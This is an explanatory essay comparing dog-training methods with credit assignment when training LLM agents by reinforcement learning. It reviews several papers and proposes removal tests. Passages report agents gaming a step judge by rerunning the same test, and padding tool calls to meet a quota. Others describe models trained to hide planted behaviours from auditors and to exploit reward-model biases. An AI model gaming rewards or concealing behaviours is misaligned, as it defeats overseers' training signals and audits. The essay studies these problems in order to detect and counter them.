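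A gate that gives a bonus only for successful attempts does not stop a useless step within a successful attempt. The models that repeated their criticisms to earn a bonus got it only when they had also made the right choice, and they still learned to repeat themselves. Fenzi's rule is stricter because she withholds the reward if the dog adds the extra step. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a method closer to hers. Its training program runs a series of checks on each attempt, and the first one that fails sets the reward. A malformed tool call gets −0.1, and the program stops before the final check, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct solution. This method requires a program that can recognise the unwanted step.

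Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, also argue that credit for steps should depend on final success. Their method, iStar, trains a second model on pairs of attempts at the same task, one better than the other. It then rewards each action by

step reward = β × log(probability under the second model ÷ probability under the agent's previous policy)

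where β sets the scale. An action gets a positive reward if the second model considers it more likely than the agent did. iStar compares each step's reward with those of all the other steps in the group to get a step advantage, and adds this to the advantage of the whole attempt:

credit = attempt advantage + α × step advantage

Liu and colleagues compared several versions on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and VisualSokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The table gives success rates.

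| Training signal | WebShop | VisualSokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Final success only | 76.6% | 85.9% |
| Step rewards added to the final reward before calculating advantages | 81.3% | 88.3% |
| Separate rewards for each token | 82.0% | 89.1% |
| iStar | 89.1% | 93.0% |

They take the gap between the second row and the last as evidence for gating. The gap supports calculating the two advantages separately, but it doesn't test whether a gate would do better, because iStar is not a strict gate either. Suppose α is 1, a failed attempt has an advantage of −1, and one of its steps has a step advantage of +1.5. The step's credit is then +0.5, so training reinforces it even though the task failed.

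Each figure in the table comes from a single run. Over three runs, iStar averaged 86.5% on WebShop and the same algorithm without step rewards averaged 77.4%. Attempts also became shorter during training as success rose, which suggests that iStar removed some unneeded actions.

Designers can also withdraw step rewards gradually, much as trainers wean an animal off food once it has learned a behaviour. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) tested this with an agent that edits videos. When good steps such as inspecting the video and reflecting earned a constant reward, the agent overused them, and 44.1% of its attempts were cut off before it finished, compared with 0.3% when only the result was rewarded. The researchers then reduced the weight of the step rewards to zero between the 20th and 30th updates. On three types of task, the agent scored 0.568, about the same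 as the 0.559 it scored with result rewards alone. On a fourth, it improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 with result rewards alone, so the early step rewards had probably taught it something useful.

### Going back to the point of error

When Lyra kept failing at a gate, Fenzi took her back there and practised the step that had gone wrong. foodforthought suggests returning a language model to the point just before its reasoning went wrong, letting it continue from there, and rewarding a better result. A human trainer could also choose a better continuation from the model's ten most likely ones.

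Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *R3L*, tested a method of this kind. The agent makes half of its attempts in the usual way. It then reviews each one, writes down what went wrong and identifies the turn where it started. It restarts from that turn with its own advice in view. For training, R3L joins the original opening to the new ending and leaves out the advice, so the agent has to learn to make the better choice without it. R3L updates the model only on the turns from the restart onward, because both versions share the opening, so the opening cannot be the reason one did better.

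On ALFWorld, the simulation of household chores, a model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 0.928 with the full R3L method and 0.720 with GRPO. Limiting the update to the new ending accounted for only a small part of this gain. When Shi and colleagues updated the opening as well, the score fell to 0.914. It fell to 0.894 without the review and retry, and to 0.881 without the extra weight that R3L gives to successful attempts.

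The method also depends on how well the agent can diagnose its own mistakes. With the same small model, 64.7% of retries improved on the original attempt in ALFWorld, but only 13.5% did in ScienceWorld, a simulation of science experiments. Shi and colleagues tested only tasks whose results a program can check.

Correcting a dog can reward it for jumping and then sitting. R3L avoids this problem because the joined example goes straight from the opening to the better choice, so the agent is not rewarded for making a mistake and then fixing it. But this part of the training gives neither credit nor blame to steps in the shared opening, so it does not remove a useless step there.

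The agent can also label an attempt as successful but inefficient, and retry from where the detour began. This alone might not remove the detour, because R3L gives the same credit to every attempt that earns the highest reward in its group. If the reward depends only on whether the task was completed, attempts with and without the detour get equal credit.

### Marking the right moment

A dog trainer has to click at the moment of the correct movement, but an RL designer has a complete record of the attempt and can assign credit afterwards. Late rewards are therefore not a problem, but it is difficult to know which steps deserve the credit. TACO, for example, reduces the credit for tokens to which the model assigned a very low probability.

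Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Using Experience Twice*, have the agent write its own marking criteria. The agent attempts a task eight times, then compares the attempts and writes four sets of criteria, such as checking an item's price before buying it. It doesn't see which attempts earned the most reward. A separate model scores every attempt against each set, and the program keeps the set whose scores best match the ranking by reward. The program then recalculates the probability of each token in the original attempts with the criteria added to the prompt. A token's credit becomes

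credit = attempt advantage + 0.01 × log(probability with criteria ÷ probability without)

A token's credit rises by 0.011 if the criteria raise its probability from 20% to 60%, and falls by the same amount if they lower it from 60% to 20%. In a successful attempt with an advantage of 1, a token whose probability fell this much would still get a credit of 0.989. The correction is too small to cancel the credit for a useless step in one update, though it could add up over many.

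Even so, training with these corrections raised the success rate on WebShop from 66.15% to 77.05% for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, and from 55.40% to 63.00% for one with 1.7 billion. Choosing good criteria mattered for the larger model, whose success rate was 69.90% when the program chose one of the four sets at random and 67.60% when the agent wrote only one set.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that matching criteria to results doesn't fully solve credit assignment. If the agent happened to open the reviews page in most of its successful attempts, a criterion about reading reviews would match the results well even if the reviews had no effect, and marking would then strengthen a superstitious behaviour. More precise marking is not always better either. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, rewards for single tokens did worse than rewards for whole steps.

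Animal trainers can also reduce a reward's effect on an error by requiring more correct work between the error and the reward. This should work poorly with GRPO, which gives a step the same credit however far it is from the reward. It should work better with an algorithm that uses an eligibility trace. If the trace keeps 81% of its strength at each step, four more correct steps reduce the error's credit to 43% of what it would be without them.

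### Marking mistakes

Some RL designers penalise a mistake where it occurs, like a trainer who uses a no-reward marker. The Laguna developers apply a penalty of −0.05 only to the tokens of a tool call that caused an error. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) uses penalties to stop an agent from fooling the model that judges its steps. That judge rewards repeated attempts to fix and retest a program, so an agent could earn the reward by running the same test several times. A separate check gives each tool call −1 if it matches a known trick of this kind and 0 otherwise. The check never gives a positive reward, so the agent cannot earn reward by exploiting it.

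Error markers made dogs less accurate in Rotenberg's experiment, but penalties helped in one comparison of agents. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) compares two agents trained with identical settings, except that one also had a penalty designed to improve its exploration. The penalised agent repeated fewer observations and revisited fewer places during training. In tests, it used fewer actions and solved far more of the games that only one agent solved. With only one run of each kind, some of the difference may be due to chance.

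### Varying the conditions

A dog that learns to sit in a class at the park may not sit at home, because it has learned to treat the park, the teacher or the biscuit in her hand as part of the cue. foodforthought recommends training in different places and with different people, with and without food. For language models, the post suggests varying the prompts and settings and including some deliberately misleading cues, but acknowledges that developers probably do this already.

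The experiments with CoinRun and Keys and Chests support this advice, since mixing in some levels that broke the usual pattern improved the agents' behaviour.

Varying the training conditions corrects an agent that relies on the wrong cue, because following that cue then sometimes leads to failure. An unnecessary step that is harmless in all the conditions never causes failure, so variety alone creates no pressure to remove it.

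### A removal test

A designer can test an agent's suspected step much as Garrett wanted to test her husband's creeping forward at traffic lights. Suppose a coding agent always runs its tests a second time before it submits a program. The designer saves the state just before the second run, then lets the agent continue from there many times, blocking the second run in half of the continuations. Everything else stays the same, and the agent doesn't learn during the experiment.

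The two success rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, will differ somewhat by chance. With *n* continuations of each kind, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about

margin = 1.96 × √[(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ÷ *n*]

The invented results below have the same success rates but different numbers of continuations.

| Continuations of each kind | Success with the step | Success without it | Change | Margin |
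|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 82% | 80% | −2.0 points | ±5.4 points |
| 4,000 | 82% | 80% | −2.0 points | ±1.7 points |

With 400 continuations of each kind, the true effect of removing the step could be anything from a loss of 7.4 points to a gain of 3.4, so a designer who saw no significant difference and called the step useless could be badly wrong. With 4,000, the range is a loss of between 0.3 and 3.7 points, so the second run of the tests probably helps.

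The designer should therefore decide beforehand how large a loss would be acceptable. If the true success rate is about 80% either way, reducing the margin of error to 2 percentage points takes about 3,100 continuations of each kind. The test should also start from many different saved states, because a step that is useless from one state may be needed from another.

A drop in success doesn't prove that the task needs the step. An agent that has always run its tests twice may do badly without the second run only because the situation is unfamiliar. The designer can check this by training a copy of the agent for a while with the step blocked, then comparing success rates again. The agent may also replace the blocked step with something similar, such as reading through the program, which would hide the step's value. The designer therefore needs to look at what the agent does instead, as well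 as how often it succeeds.

This method could also check the tool calls that Ye and colleagues classified as removable based on another model's judgment. Rerunning the agent without a call would measure the effect of removing it.

### Asking a model what it has learned

Researchers can run a removal test only once they suspect a particular step. OpenAI's audit of creature words likewise began only after people had noticed the words. Anthropic researchers have tried to get a model to describe its own learned behaviours. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a language model, giving each a known behaviour, such as mentioning tidal pools in every context. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra parameters, that makes each copy describe its behaviour when asked. The same adapter can be added to other models fine-tuned from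 the same original.

Shenoy and colleagues tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with planted behaviours that they were trained not to admit to. For 50 of the models, at least some of the adapter's descriptions were correct. The researchers also gave the adapter to an AI agent that investigated each model and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. At least one guess was right in 59% of investigations, compared with 53% when the agent used the next best tool.

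Another test is closer to the case of the creature words. It used a model trained to show 52 behaviours that exploit biases in reward models, the models that score answers during training. With the adapter, the model described 16 of the 52, including one it had not been directly trained to show. It never mentioned their shared goal of getting high scores from reward models.

The adapter also produces many false reports. A model with no planted behaviour often describes one from the adapter's training examples. The adapter was worse at finding behaviours that were in the model before the adapter's training began. For two such behaviours, it gave correct descriptions in 8% and 10% of answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the behaviours after that training. The method is also expensive because it requires training many models.

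Researchers had planted nearly all of these behaviours, so the results don't show how well an adapter would detect a useless tool call that an agent had picked up by accident. An adapter's report is best treated as a suggestion for what to count or remove.

### What an agent's trainer can do that a dog's cannot

An agent's designer can copy the agent before a change in training, train one copy with the change and another without it, and compare them. The designer can also discard a copy that the experiment has spoiled. If a dog's trainer blocks a spin for a week and the dog then stops spinning, she can't find out what the same dog would have done without that week. She also can't repeat the removal test 8,000 times from the same starting point, because the dog gets tired and full and learns something from every attempt.

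Replaying an attempt exactly requires control over the environment as well as the agent. A program can restore a maze or a folder of files, but a live website may have changed since the last attempt, and a robot arm won't return an object to exactly the same position. The designer also has to record or fix any random choices.

Some of the trainers' advice has no clear counterpart in RL. For example, Fenzi recommends early rewards to protect a beginner's confidence. An agent does not need this encouragement, although it does need enough successful attempts to learn from.

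Another difference is that a useless movement uses up an animal's energy and time, and may leave it with less food. In training, a wasted step lowers an agent's return only if the reward function penalises it, later rewards are discounted, or the number of steps is limited.

Animals don't reliably drop useless movements just because they take effort. The Brelands' pigs, for example, kept rooting their coins. So penalizing an agent for effort would not guarantee that it drops every useless step.

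### When a penalty removes useful checks

Designers often penalise effort by penalising length, but this can also discourage useful checking. A check takes extra steps and usually leaves the answer unchanged. Suppose a model gets 10% of its answers wrong before checking, and a check corrects 30% of those mistakes. The check raises the success rate by 3 points, which adds 0.03 to the average reward if a correct answer earns 1. If the penalty for the check's length is 0.04, the model earns more by skipping it, and its accuracy falls. On harder problems, where 40% of its first answers are wrong, the same check would add 0.12, so the model should keep it. But the same parameters may control checking on easy and hard problems, so a penalty on the easy ones could reduce checking on both.

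GRPO can make this worse because it magnifies small differences in reward, as it did when a model learned to split its steps. If the model solves an easy problem in all four attempts and checks its answer in two of them, the 0.04 penalty discourages checking as strongly as if those two answers had been wrong.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measured this kind of damage. A penalty on the length of the whole attempt shortened reasoning by more than 56% on average but lowered accuracy on MATH-500 by 3.9 points. The paper's method directs the penalty at the steps it estimates are least important. Answers averaged 3,486 tokens with this method, compared with 4,676 when the same total penalty was spread evenly across the steps. Average accuracy was 53.4% in both cases.

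*Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) also found that a penalty can work if it adapts to the problem. Models trained with such a penalty did less redundant checking and gave shorter answers, with little loss of accuracy, even on subjects outside their mathematics training. Ye and colleagues' penalty on tool calls had more mixed results.

A removal test can miss the loss of a check that matters only occasionally. If a check prevents a serious error in one attempt out of 200, removing it lowers the success rate by only half a percentage point, which even the larger removal test above would probably not detect. The designer would have to test the check on attempts that already contain such an error.

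The Laguna developers penalised an agent by 0.1 if it stopped before making a minimum number of tool calls. They tuned this minimum to keep the agent from giving up before it had verified its solution. But the rule counts all tool calls, whatever their purpose, so an agent could also satisfy it with calls that verify nothing.
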